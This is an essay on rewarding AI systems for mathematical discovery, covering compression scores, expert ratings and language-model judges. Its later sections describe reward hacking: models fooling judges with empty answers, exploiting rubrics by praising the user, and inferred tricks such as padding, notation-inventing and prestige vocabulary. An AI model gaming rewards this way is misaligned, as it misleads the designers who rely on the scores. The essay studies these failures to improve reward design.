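Suppose that a phrase of L symbols occurs n times in a text, and we define one new symbol to stand for it. Each occurrence becomes L − 1 symbols shorter. The definition has to give the phrase once in full next to its new name, which costs L + 1 symbols. The score is therefore

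saving = n(L − 1) − (L + 1).

Replacing a 12-symbol phrase with a single symbol saves 11 symbols per use, but the definition takes 13. Fifty uses therefore save 50 × 11 − 13 = 537 symbols, while a single use adds 2. The word "prime" saves space in the same way, since without it we would have to keep writing "a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself".

If the system then writes 1,000 more statements that contain the phrase, the saving rises to 1,050 × 11 − 13 = 11,537 symbols, although the system has added no mathematics. Scoring the percentage saved does not prevent this. If the original text had 10,000 symbols, the definition saved about 5 per cent of it. If each new statement consists only of the phrase, the definition saves 52 per cent of the padded text. This example is hypothetical, but any system that writes the text it is scored on could do the same.

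### Paying for progress

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) proposed rewarding improvements in compression. In his theory, observers find data beautiful when they can compress them well. Their interest depends on how fast their compression is improving, so beauty they already know is boring. He calls an unusually large improvement a discovery. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) writes that the drive to improve compression motivates pure mathematicians, as well as infants, composers and comedians.

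We can write a simple version of the reward as

reward = (length of the record under the old method) − (length of the same record under the new method).

An agent might store the first thousand square numbers digit by digit. When it notices that the gaps between them are the odd numbers 3, 5, 7 and so on, it can replace the list with a short rule, and it earns a large reward. After that, it earns nothing more from the squares. It never earns anything from a list of random digits, because it never finds a shorter description of the list.

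Rewarding progress stops the padding trick if the agent writes its extra statements after defining the new symbol, because its compression method hasn't improved. But if the agent first writes 1,050 statements the long way and then introduces the abbreviation, it earns the full 11,537 symbols as progress. The reward removes the incentive to keep repeating a known pattern, but an agent that chooses its own data can still create new patterns and then be rewarded for discovering them.

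### A small library close to many theorems

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) applies compression to a library of theorems. The goal is a library that takes few bits to write down but from which many statements can be proved within k steps. Suppose a theorem takes 15 steps to prove, and 8 of those steps establish a lemma. Once the lemma is in the library, citing it takes one step, so the proof takes 8 steps, which is within the limit if k = 10. If the lemma does this for hundreds of theorems, it is well worth the bits it adds to the library.

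The penalty on space discourages a conjecturer from joining ten easy facts with "and" to imitate difficulty. Bengio and Whitammer point out that a theorem that joins many others has about the same description length as all of them together, so joining them gains nothing. An ugly variant of a theorem already in the library gains nothing either, unless it is shorter or helps to prove more.

The harder problem is how to count the statements within reach. From any theorem P we can derive "P or Q" in one step for every statement Q in the language, which gives infinitely many statements, almost all of them worthless. A count becomes useful only once someone decides which statements matter and how much, which is the question the score was meant to answer. Bengio and Whitammer recognise that the objective takes too much computation to evaluate directly, and suggest approximations such as measuring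 how often a theorem is used, or testing whether the library helps a learner guess which statements in a held-out part of mathlib are provable.

The essay also proposes a generator that samples conjectures in proportion to their scores instead of looking only for the highest-scoring one. This would make the output more varied, but it would still favour anything the score overrates. The essay only makes proposals and reports no experiments.

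### Inventing definitions for thousands of proofs

An older project had already optimised a compression score on real proofs. Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban, in *Automated Proof Compression by Invention of New Definitions*, wanted to make the long, unreadable proofs found by automatic provers easier to follow. Their program looks for the definition D that minimises

weight of D + weight of the proof after applying D,

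where the weight is normally the number of symbols and variables. It applies the best definition it can find throughout the proof, adds the definition to the text, and starts again. It stops when no further definition makes the total smaller.

They illustrate the calculation with a function f applied n times to a constant a. If a new symbol d stands for m applications of f, the definition has weight m + 4. For n = 100, the original expression has 101 symbols. The best choice is m = 10, which gives a definition of weight 14. The expression becomes d(d(…(a)…)), with ten d's and weight 11, for a total of 25.

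Vyskočil and his colleagues ran the program on 7,807 proofs from TPTP, a standard library of problems for automatic provers. It finished 4,890 of them within the 60-second limit, and the median proof shrank to 81 per cent of its original weight. Only 135 shrank to less than half.

Although the program only counts symbols, some of its definitions were good. In two proofs about loops, which are algebraic structures where multiplication need not be associative, it first defined the right inverse and soon after the left inverse. In three proofs about another kind of algebra, it immediately picked out the expression xy·zu, which specialists already considered important.

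But Vyskočil and colleagues report that few of the definitions had a good mathematical meaning, and describe the overall output as "a mess". In one proof about algebra, the program's only definition was a three-place symbol meaning "A equals B times C". Using it in about two thirds of the lines cut the weight from 726 to 705. The program was therefore gaming the score in actual runs, mostly with definitions that saved very few symbols each time but were used often.

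An even more effective abbreviation is a four-place symbol Q(x, y, z, w) for the equation f(x, y) = f(z, w). It turns 7 symbols into 5, and in many algebraic proofs nearly every line has this form. A reader has to memorise Q and translate it back each time, so the proof becomes shorter but harder to read.

Vyskočil and colleagues suggest giving the equals sign a weight of zero. The three-place symbol then saves nothing, because both versions weigh 4. The four-place symbol still saves 1, because it reduces the weight from 6 to 5. They also suggest a learning penalty, which makes each new symbol weigh one more than the heaviest symbol in its definition. Q then weighs 2, and Q(x, y, z, w) weighs 6. If we adopt both repairs, Q saves nothing.

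The learning penalty stops bare abbreviations, but it could also stop a program from building a deep theory. If each definition uses the previous one, a concept at the end of a chain of 50 definitions weighs 51 every time it appears. People find long chains of definitions hard to learn, but once they know a concept well they seldom think about the whole chain.

### Compression in mathlib

With Mathlib, researchers can measure compression across a large part of mathematics. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from the far larger collection of all valid deductions. They compare definitions to place notation. Writing 999,999 in single strokes takes 999,999 symbols, but adding one new symbol for each power of ten from 10 to 100,000 reduces that to 54. They prove that no comparably small vocabulary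 achieves this for arbitrary strings in which order matters, so most such strings can't be compressed this way.

For each item in mathlib, they compare two lengths. The wrapped length is the number of tokens, roughly words and symbols, in its Lean source. The unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols left after repeatedly replacing every reference with its full content, down to Lean's core. They found that the median wrapped length stays around 50 to 120 tokens however many layers of references an item rests on, while the unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest item unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

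They then define two scores for a program that explores mathematics:

T₀ = unwrapped length / wrapped length

I₀ = wrapped length of the proof / wrapped length of the statement.

They informally call T₀ "taste" and I₀ "interest". A high T₀ means that definitions and earlier results greatly shorten the item. A high I₀ means that a short statement needs a long proof, as Fermat's last theorem does.

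Both scores have serious flaws. Mathlib contains a theorem that zero is infinitesimal in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely small ones. Its source has 8 tokens and unwraps to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. The theorem is nearly trivial and scores this high only because it mentions a construction with many layers. A program could get equally high scores by writing endless short remarks about such constructions. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that mathlib's abbreviations and trivial special cases add little compression of their own, and that T₀ might push an agent towards abstraction for its own sake.

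They also explain how to game I₀. A formal system can express the statement that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. If k is enormous but has a short description, the statement is short, but a theorem of Pavel Pudlák implies that any proof of it within the system needs at least about √k symbols. Each such k gives another theorem with a huge score, though hardly anyone would want to read them all. Nobody has reported a program doing this, so for now the exploit is theoretical.

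To fix this, Aksenov and colleagues propose a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A reader moves through the library at random, usually following a reference from the current item to something it uses, but sometimes jumping to an item chosen in proportion to a mixture of T₀ and I₀. An item's new score is the share of time the reader spends there. This favours results that support other high-scoring results. The remark that zero is infinitesimal would get few visits through references, but the jumps could still land on it often because its T₀ is huge. A program could also repeat the padding trick by adding thousands of such remarks to raise the scores of whatever they refer to.

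When they counted only definitions and similar items as abbreviations, and left out lemmas and theorems, they got little compression. This is some evidence against the idea that the compression comes from good definitions. Much of the saving in mathlib seems to come from proving a fact once and citing it afterwards.

### Do human-written libraries compress better?

Mathlib is highly compressible, but to learn whether compressible mathematics is the kind people value, we need to compare mathlib with mathematics that people did not carefully select. Two studies from late 2026 make this comparison.

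Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, looked at intermediate claims inside proofs, using 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics. A claim with a proof of size p, used u times, shortens the whole proof if

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

In the same symbol-counting formula, with p = 12 and u = 50, the left side exceeds the right by 588 − 51 = 537. Aryal estimated how far each proof could shrink if every repeated piece were proved once and reused, and what share of that reduction the proof had already achieved. The share was 31 per cent for OpenAI's proofs and 73 per cent for mathlib's. Part of the gap comes from automatic tactics, which are commands that generate long stretches of proof. In proofs that used none, the shares were 55 per cent for OpenAI and 86 per cent for mathlib.

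That is reasonable evidence that compression tracks something about careful human writing. But Aryal also found that 74 per cent of the intermediate claims in mathlib are used exactly once. These claims make proofs slightly longer, and people include them anyway because they organise the argument. A program trained to minimise length would remove them, making the proofs harder to read.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared mathlib with two other libraries reviewed by people and four written by AI systems with little review. On a score for reuse, weighted by length, mathlib got 7.9, the other human-written libraries 5.3 and 7.1, and the AI-written ones between 2.2 and 4.3. But each AI-written library falls within the range of ordinary human work, since mathlib's 26 subject areas score from 2.1 to 21.1, and larger areas tend to score higher.

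A variant of T₀ did worse. In powers of two, mathlib scored 73, the AI-written libraries 74, 95, 115 and 166, and the other human-written libraries 42 and 201. If a system were trained to raise this number, matching mathlib's score would not show that its work resembled mathlib in any other way. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether any of their statistics track what reviewers mean by quality.

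These numbers also depend on the language. Aksenov and colleagues counted source tokens because a tactic such as `simp`, which simplifies expressions automatically, is a single token but can expand into many references. Counting references made some items look much longer even though their mathematics was no deeper. Defining "prime" also earns no credit in a language that already has a symbol for it. In information theory, the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be far larger than the 537 symbols at stake in one definition.

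### Fixed texts and held-out theorems

The simplest defence against padding is to score definitions on a text that the system cannot change. The 1,000 extra statements then do not affect the score, and the saving stays at 537. Vyskočil and colleagues proposed something similar with Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics. They would expand all its definitions into basic set theory, let the program invent its own, and compare these with the ones people had chosen.

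Even when the text is fixed, a definition can score well by fitting peculiarities of that text. In their most successful compression, the first definition had a weight of 86 and shortened a 2,277-symbol proof by almost half. It stood for one deeply nested expression full of specific constants, so it would probably save nothing in a proof about anything else. We can detect this by choosing definitions using one set of proofs and measuring how much they shorten another.

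Testing on held-out proofs does not rule out the abbreviation Q, however, because new algebraic proofs are also full of equations of the form f(x, y) = f(z, w), and Q would save symbols there too. We need to count the steps in a proof as well as the symbols. Q saves no steps, because Vyskočil and colleagues' program leaves the reasoning unchanged: each step expands the definitions, makes the original inference and abbreviates the result again. A concept such as the inverse of an element can save steps, because it comes with lemmas that a prover can cite instead of repeating the arguments behind them.

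A better test would therefore give a prover the new definition and its basic lemmas, and measure whether it needs fewer steps to prove held-out theorems. The score should include a penalty for the length of everything added, or the system could store as many theorems as possible. Someone has to decide how many symbols a saved step is worth, much as HR's users had to choose weights. Like FERMAT's list, a test on existing theorems may give no credit to a definition that opens a new subject, and the length penalty would then make its score negative.

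### Three definitions of a polyhedron

Some real definitions show what a compression score would have made of good mathematics at the time. In *Proofs and Refutations*, written as a classroom dialogue, the philosopher Imre Lakatos reconstructs the history of Euler's formula for polyhedra,

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

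If a polyhedron is any solid with flat polygonal faces, Euler's theorem is false. A student in Lakatos's dialogue keeps rescuing it by changing the definition to exclude each new counterexample, a habit Lakatos calls monster-barring. The extreme version, also suggested in the dialogue, is to define a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2.

This definition would score very well on a text that contained only Euler's theorem and its proof, because the theorem stays the same length and the proof shrinks to one line. It is useless for anything else, because we have to count a solid's vertices, edges and faces before we can call it a polyhedron, and by then we already know what the theorem says about it. Testing the definition on held-out problems would quickly reveal this.

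Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails for a counterexample and turn it into a condition of the theorem. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the picture frame, so the theorem should be about surfaces that can be flattened in this way. The condition is longer than the student's definition and does not shorten the proof, but it identifies what matters about the shape. Mathematicians later obtained the more general formula V − E + F = 2 − 2g for a closed surface with g holes through it, divided into simple polygonal pieces. It correctly gives 0 for the frame, which has one hole, and 2 for each of the hollow cube's two surfaces, outer and inner, so it covers both monsters that the student wanted to exclude.

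### Prime numbers and Legendre's abbreviation

In two essays published in 2008, the philosopher Jamie Tappenden asks why mathematicians regard some definitions as the right ones. One of his examples is the prime numbers. In the school definition, a prime is divisible only by 1 and itself. In a more advanced definition, p is prime if, whenever p divides a product ab, it divides a or b. The two definitions are equivalent for whole numbers above 1, and once someone has proved this, writers can use whichever suits them. A compression score computed on a book about whole numbers would therefore give the second little or no advantage.

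The definitions come apart in larger number systems. If we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole, then

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

Here 2 has no nontrivial factorisation, so it passes the natural extension of the school test, but it fails the second test because it divides the product on the right without dividing either factor. Mathematicians built the theory of factorisation in such systems around the second property, which is now the general definition of a prime. The evidence for that choice came from mathematics that did not exist when people first studied primes.

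Tappenden's other main example makes it harder to separate concepts from abbreviations. For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol (a/p) is 0 if p divides a. Otherwise, it is 1 if a leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 if it does not. This definition looks like three unrelated cases joined together. Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced the symbol in 1798 partly as shorthand for an expression he expected to use often.

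The shorthand turned out to have its own rules, such as (ab/p) = (a/p)(b/p). Squares that are not multiples of 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1. The rule then gives (6/7) = −1 without searching for a square root. The symbol also lets us state compactly the law of quadratic reciprocity, which relates (p/q) to (q/p) for two odd primes. Later number theorists generalised both the law and the symbol. According to Tappenden, these developments are why we can regard the definition as natural.

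If Vyskočil and colleagues' program had proposed the Legendre symbol, an inspector might reasonably have dismissed it as another abbreviation. Rules that reject every abbreviation as soon as it is proposed would also have rejected the symbol. Gangloff's idea of keeping new definitions provisionally would have given it time to prove useful.

### The price of schemes

Alexander Grothendieck's schemes take much longer to define. Algebraic geometers traditionally studied the shapes formed by solutions of polynomial equations, usually over a field such as the complex numbers. Grothendieck began instead with any commutative ring, a system with addition, subtraction and a multiplication in which order does not matter. He took its prime ideals as the points of a space. These are certain sets of elements of the ring that satisfy a version of the second definition of a prime. A scheme is built by gluing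 such spaces together, along with the algebraic functions on them.

The extra generality has immediate uses. The equations x = 0 and x² = 0 have the same solution but give different schemes, so schemes can show that the solution counts twice in x² = 0. The whole numbers also become a space, with one point for each prime and one more for zero, so mathematicians can apply geometric methods to questions about whole numbers.

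Setting all this up took a lot of writing. Between 1960 and 1967 Grothendieck, working with Jean Dieudonné, published four of the thirteen planned chapters of *Éléments de géométrie algébrique*, which came to about 1,500 pages. The benefits took longer to appear. In 1974 Pierre Deligne published a proof of the last of the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions of equations over finite fields, using tools that Grothendieck and his collaborators had built on schemes. Gerd Faltings's 1983 proof of the Mordell conjecture also relied on the new geometry.

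To illustrate how a compression score would have treated this, suppose a theory takes 1,000,000 symbols to set up and shortens each later proof that uses it by 5,000 (the numbers are invented). After 40 proofs its score is −800,000, so a system that drops anything scoring below zero would abandon it. It breaks even after 200 proofs, and after 1,000 its score is +4,000,000.

Even this is too simple, because measuring a saving requires two versions of the same proof, and sometimes only one exists. Nobody has written Deligne's proof in the language of the 1940s, and perhaps nobody could have found it in that language. The logician George Boolos gave an extreme example in 1984, an inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas but whose proof without them is too long to write down in the physical universe. Compression gives these lemmas an enormous score, which seems right, though their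 main benefit is that they make the proof possible to write at all.

Aksenov and colleagues' measurements reflect the power of schemes in a way, since the item in mathlib with about 10¹⁰⁴ unwrapped symbols is a theorem about them. But that figure depends on a theory that people had already built and formalised. A designer could let a system add many more symbols than it saves while it develops an ambitious theory. That would protect a future theory as powerful as schemes, but it would equally protect a 1,500-page theory that never helps anyone to prove anything. A designer counting the symbols saved by 1960 could not have told schemes from such a theory.

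## Rewarding what experts or language models call interesting

A designer in 1960 could have scored schemes by asking other mathematicians what they thought of them, instead of by counting symbols. To turn such opinions into a reward, the designer asks experts which of two conjectures is more interesting, fits a model that predicts their choices, and trains a system to score well under that model. Experts are slow and expensive, so designers often use a judge model instead, which is a language model that grades another system's output.

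### From choices to a reward

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item x a score r(x) and assumes that

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If two items have equal scores, experts should choose each half the time. If they choose one three times out of four, its score is higher than the other's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

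For a fixed list of items, a program looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A reward also has to score conjectures that no expert has seen, so designers train a neural network to compute r(x) from the text of x. They then train the generating system to increase

r(x) − λ × (departure from the original system),

where the second term discourages outputs very unlike the ones that the experts compared.

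Pairwise choices determine only the differences between scores, since adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward based on these choices can therefore rank ten dull conjectures without showing that all ten are dull. Ratings on a fixed scale could show this if the experts use the scale in the same way.

### Do mathematicians agree?

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, studied the words mathematicians use to describe proofs. They started from Tao's list of good qualities and drew up 80 adjectives, such as "deep", "tedious" and "fruitful". They then asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to each think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each adjective described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

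Four factors are far fewer than Tao's twenty-one qualities, but they leave out a lot of what the mathematicians said. Even with a fifth factor, for adjectives that hardly anyone used, the statistical model accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The study also could not test whether the participants agreed with each other, because they were all thinking of different proofs.

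In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein showed 112 mathematicians the same proof. The theorem says that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with the closest pair made up of a line through at least two of the points and another of the points not on that line. If the line contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point, and they would give an even closer pair, which is a contradiction. The proof comes from a collection of supposedly perfect proofs, whose editors called this one "simply the best".

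Most participants were less impressed, with 60.4 per cent rating it below the midpoint of the aesthetics scale and 31.5 per cent above. They also disagreed widely about its intricacy, precision and usefulness. Neither research area nor career stage explained the differences, so a designer could not have removed them by asking only professors or only pure mathematicians.

Pairwise choices gave a more encouraging result. In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates which of two equations was more beautiful. Each participant made 20 such choices among 20 equations. The researchers then computed Bradley–Terry scores for the equations from the choices of random groups of 12 participants. The average correlation between two groups of the same kind was 0.72 for both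 sets of mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates.

The correlation between the scores from the full British and Chinese groups of mathematicians was 0.85. By a standard formula, two groups of 24 from the same country should correlate at about 0.84, so the comparison shows no sign of a cultural difference. In a smaller test, 31 mathematicians compared eight proofs, and the correlation between groups was 0.64.

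The two results are compatible. Mathematicians might rank proofs in much the same order but disagree about how good a proof must be before they call it "striking". An experiment with one proof can't detect agreement about order. The averages of two groups can also agree well even when individuals often disagree. Pairwise choices therefore look like the better data for a designer, but they don't show whether anything on the list is good enough to keep.

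### Beauty and importance

These studies covered beauty or a wide range of qualities, whereas a discovery system needs a way to predict which ideas will prove fruitful. In the study of 80 adjectives, "beautiful" correlated modestly with "fruitful" (0.35) and "useful" (0.32). Readers who called a proof "fruitful" expected it to lead somewhere, but nobody checked whether it did. "Deep" and "profound" belonged almost entirely to the aesthetic dimension and had little to do with utility.

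The participants' ratings of "beautiful" and "simple" also had a correlation of only 0.08, which gives no support to the old idea that beauty is simplicity. However, Sa and colleagues found that shorter equations tended to win. For the British mathematicians, each additional character lowered an equation's score by 0.089 on average. Character count is a crude measure of simplicity, but a reward model could easily learn it.

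Laplace's equation appeared in the study in its compact form, Δφ = 0, which has four characters, and ranked seventh of the twenty. With the derivatives in three dimensions written out, it has about 22. If the trend also held between different ways of writing the same equation, the short form would score 1.6 points higher than the long one and win about 83 per cent of comparisons with it. A generator could then increase its reward by inventing notation, just as the program that compressed proofs reduced its symbol count with abbreviations. This is only a possible exploit, because the study did not test rewritten versions of the same equation.

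The ranking is good evidence that beauty and importance differ. The British mathematicians ranked 3² + 4² = 5² twelfth, above the standard equations for predator and prey populations (eighteenth) and the second Bianchi identity (last), which is essential to Einstein's theory of gravity. The undergraduates' scores correlated at 0.78 with the mathematicians'. That is convenient for collecting data, but it suggests that the question didn't draw much on research experience.

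For *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (2014), Zeki, Romaya and colleagues asked 15 young mathematicians to rate the beauty of 60 formulae, then to rate them again about two weeks later in a brain scanner as ugly, neutral or beautiful. Activity in part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rose with the beauty ratings, even after allowing for how well each person understood the formulae. Earlier experiments had linked the same region to beauty in paintings and music.

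This suggests that mathematicians who call a formula beautiful are reporting a real experience, but nobody in the study rated how important the formulas were. The formula most consistently rated ugly was Ramanujan's infinite series for 1/π. Each term adds about eight correct digits, and the series helped set a record for computing π in the 1980s.

The mathematicians' two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61, although switching from an eleven-point scale to three categories probably lowered the correlation. In three cases, a mathematician gave a formula the highest possible score and then called it ugly in the scanner. A reward model trained on one set of ratings would learn some of this noise.

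A more serious problem for a reward is that people may like an argument because they think they understand it. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) asked undergraduates to rate a proof's beauty and how well they understood it, then gave them two tests of understanding. The beauty ratings were moderately associated with how well students said they understood the proof, but had almost no association with their test results. If experts react similarly, a system trained on their ratings could score well by writing text that makes readers feel they have understood it, even if they have not gained the understanding that Thurston wanted.

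### Human and model ratings of problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared people with 12 language models on interest itself. They recruited 63 people through a crowdsourcing site and had each rate ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. There were 18 problems in all. Eight came from American school competitions, and eight were variants of these that the researchers wrote by hand. One variant, for example, replaced

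9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101

with the same calculation in larger numbers. (Both come to 2.) The other two problems were controls, including "What is 28 + 13?"

Mishra and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in people's average interest ratings each model's average ratings could explain. The share ranged from 48 to 78 per cent. When they split the people into two random halves, one half's ratings explained about 72 per cent of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as one small group of people predicted another's. That is impressive, though part of the task was easy because the set included problems as simple as "28 + 13".

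The models' ratings of interest followed their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. For a typical participant, the two ratings shared 47 per cent of their variation. For OpenAI's o3 the figure was 96 per cent, and for the other models designed to reason at length it was around 90 per cent. A reward based on o3's ratings of interest would therefore be close to a difficulty reward, and it might be possible to game it in the same ways as the difficulty reward used in self-play.

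The models' reasons also differed from people's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 participants rated how important criteria such as a simple and elegant statement were to them, and their answers covered the full range from "not important" to "very important". Mishra and colleagues put the same questions to each model 50 times, and most models gave only one or two different answers for each criterion. Two models from Mistral came much closer to the human spread.

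When the olympiad participants explained why particular problems interested them, the reasons they chose most often were that the statement was simple and elegant, that the solution needed no sophisticated techniques, and that the solution was elegant. These standards are sensible for a contest, but favouring solutions without sophisticated techniques would count against most theorems about schemes, so a reward for research needs judgements from researchers.

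The most important result for training is that the models were poor judges of problems that models had written. Mishra and colleagues generated 90 problems with three models, removed the invalid ones by hand and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest. The participants found many of them interesting, and the average ratings for the three generators were between 59 and 63. But the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings, which was not statistically significant, whereas the models' correlations on the original set were between about 0.69 and 0.88.

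Agreement may have fallen partly because the new problems varied less in how interesting they were, since they probably included nothing as dull as "28 + 13". Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models also write different kinds of problems from people, because the two sets formed separate clusters when their texts were compared. In either case, the models' agreement with people on human-written problems was a poor guide to their agreement on generated ones, which are the only kind a system in training produces.

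Human raters also gave a high score to a flawed problem. It was rated second most interesting in its batch, with an average of 75 out of 100, and asks for the remainder when *d* is divided by *i*. As printed, its equations give *d* = 11.4 and *i* = 3, but remainders normally make sense only for whole numbers. The raters were judging how interesting the problem was and were not required to check it. A reward based on their ratings would still have encouraged the system to write more problems like this one.

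### A judge among research theorems

School problems are far from research, but Gangloff tested judges on theorems in his study of mathlib. His main judge, an open model with 32 billion parameters, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. The model was given only each theorem's statement, not its name. It ranked a theorem marked as a main result above another from the same subfield in 76 per cent of pairs. Gangloff's features alone scored 78 per cent, and combining them with the judge raised this to 81 per cent.

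The judge did best on theorems from curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems. Gangloff attributes this to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. That knowledge is useful for recognising existing mathematics, but a new theorem can't yet belong to the canon. On definitions, the judge did little better than chance, ranking a main definition above another in 55 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

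Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. Some were special cases, some were weaker statements, and some were generalisations that added nothing of interest. After he removed the most trivial ones, the judge ranked the original theorem above all its remaining variants in 45 per cent of cases, while a random choice would have picked it in 26 per cent. Mistakes like those in the other 55 per cent would matter a great deal in training, because a generator can easily produce a dozen variants of every theorem.

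### Training against a judge

Neither Gangloff nor Mishra and colleagues trained a system to score well with their judges, so their results show where the judges are weak but not how quickly a system would find those weaknesses. Experiments on other tasks give some idea of how quickly that can happen.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens as a language model's answers are optimised more strongly against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices and optimised the answers against these. The other models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

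One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and his colleagues found that the large model's score then followed a simple curve,

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance d measures how far the selected answers are from the system's ordinary output, while α and β depend on the reward model. For example, α could be 1 and β could be 0.25.

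| Answers to choose from | True gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 |

With these invented values, choosing from 150 conjectures is better than choosing from 10, but choosing from a million is much worse. A designer who watched only the judge's score would see it keep improving. Larger reward models and more training data helped in the experiments, but designers still need some outside measurement to know when to stop.

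Judges can also accept answers that have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, studies judges that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. The team noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the system began to write only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted. In further tests, which included mathematics questions, several widely used models could accept even a single colon as a correct answer. Training a judge on examples of such empty answers, marked as wrong, removed most of the problem.

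This gaming occurred on mathematical questions, but the judge was marking answers rather than rating interest. Marking should have been easier, because the judge was given the correct answer.

Written rubrics make a judge's standards more explicit by giving points for separate criteria, but a model can still game them. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by a team mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that a model trained on open-ended tasks such as writing learned to exploit particular criteria. The team studied the model's outputs and added a rubric against its tricks, which included praising the user's question and its own answer. Lenat had caught Eurisko's H59 in much the same way.

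The guide that Bailey and colleagues used in self-play is a more hopeful example from mathematics. This rubric judge kept the conjecturer's statements from becoming bloated throughout a long run. But it did not have the harder task of deciding which problems deserve attention, and GPT-4o's scoring programs for FERMAT had done badly at a similar task.

### Pleasing a judge of mathematics

The following exploits are inferences from these results. No system described here learned them by training on ratings of interest. All of them can use true statements, so a proof checker would not catch them.

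A system could exaggerate the connection between two subjects. For example, a number n is refactorable if it is divisible by its number of divisors. A cyclic group of order n, which behaves like the hours on a clock with n hours, has exactly one subgroup for each divisor of n, so n is refactorable exactly when the number of subgroups of this group divides its order. This only restates the definition in terms of groups, but a judge that gives points for unexpected connections might well reward it for linking number theory and group theory. A better test would be whether a prover can use facts about groups to prove something about refactorable numbers more easily than before.

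A system can gain points even more easily by restating a trivial result in technical vocabulary. "The sum of two even numbers is even" becomes "the kernel of the reduction map from ℤ to ℤ/2ℤ is closed under addition". Prestige can sway human experts as well. Sa and colleagues describe a later experiment by Inglis and Aberdein in which half of 203 mathematicians were told that a proof came from the collection of perfect proofs. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof higher than those who didn't, while applied mathematicians showed no such effect. A system can imitate the language of fashionable papers to make its results seem prestigious. Designers could have another model restate each result in plain terms before the judge sees it, although some important ideas need the technical language.

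False generality is harder to remove by rewriting. In the theory built on the squared condition, a system could replace the exponent 2 with any number above 1, and the interval with a cube in any number of dimensions. Every theorem would look much more general, but all the functions would still be constant. Gangloff's experiment with variants is direct evidence that a judge often fails to pick out the right version of a theorem, though he does not report that it prefers generalisations. A designer could expose this theory by requiring a non-constant example before the judge sees any theorem.

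The judge may also be unable to check whether an idea is new. A judge that searched the literature for "refactorable" could miss earlier work on the same concept under the name "tau numbers", as Colton did. A system that can choose its own names can repeatedly make old ideas look new. Overlooking a new idea may be a worse error, since a judge that relies on the canon has little basis for recognising an idea that resembles nothing in it.

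### The case for using judges

There is still a good case for judges, because a judge can assess the content of a statement that nobody anticipated. HR's measures gave high marks to arbitrary ways of sorting numbers, and FERMAT's list could not reward an idea that was not on it. Gangloff also tested whether his judge was merely remembering famous papers. On 1,418 papers posted after the model's release, it was slightly better at picking out the results that authors had put in their introductions than on older papers, so it must have learned something that carries over to new work.

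*OMNI* (2023) addresses open-ended learning, in which an AI system keeps acquiring new skills without a fixed final goal. Such a system could always learn more tasks, but most are pointless variations that formal measures of novelty have trouble excluding. OMNI uses a language model to choose tasks that are worth learning as well as learnable, on the grounds that the model has read a great deal of what people wrote about things that interested them. The approach is attractive for mathematics, where production rules also create endless variations, but OMNI's results come from agents in simulated worlds and are not evidence about theorems.

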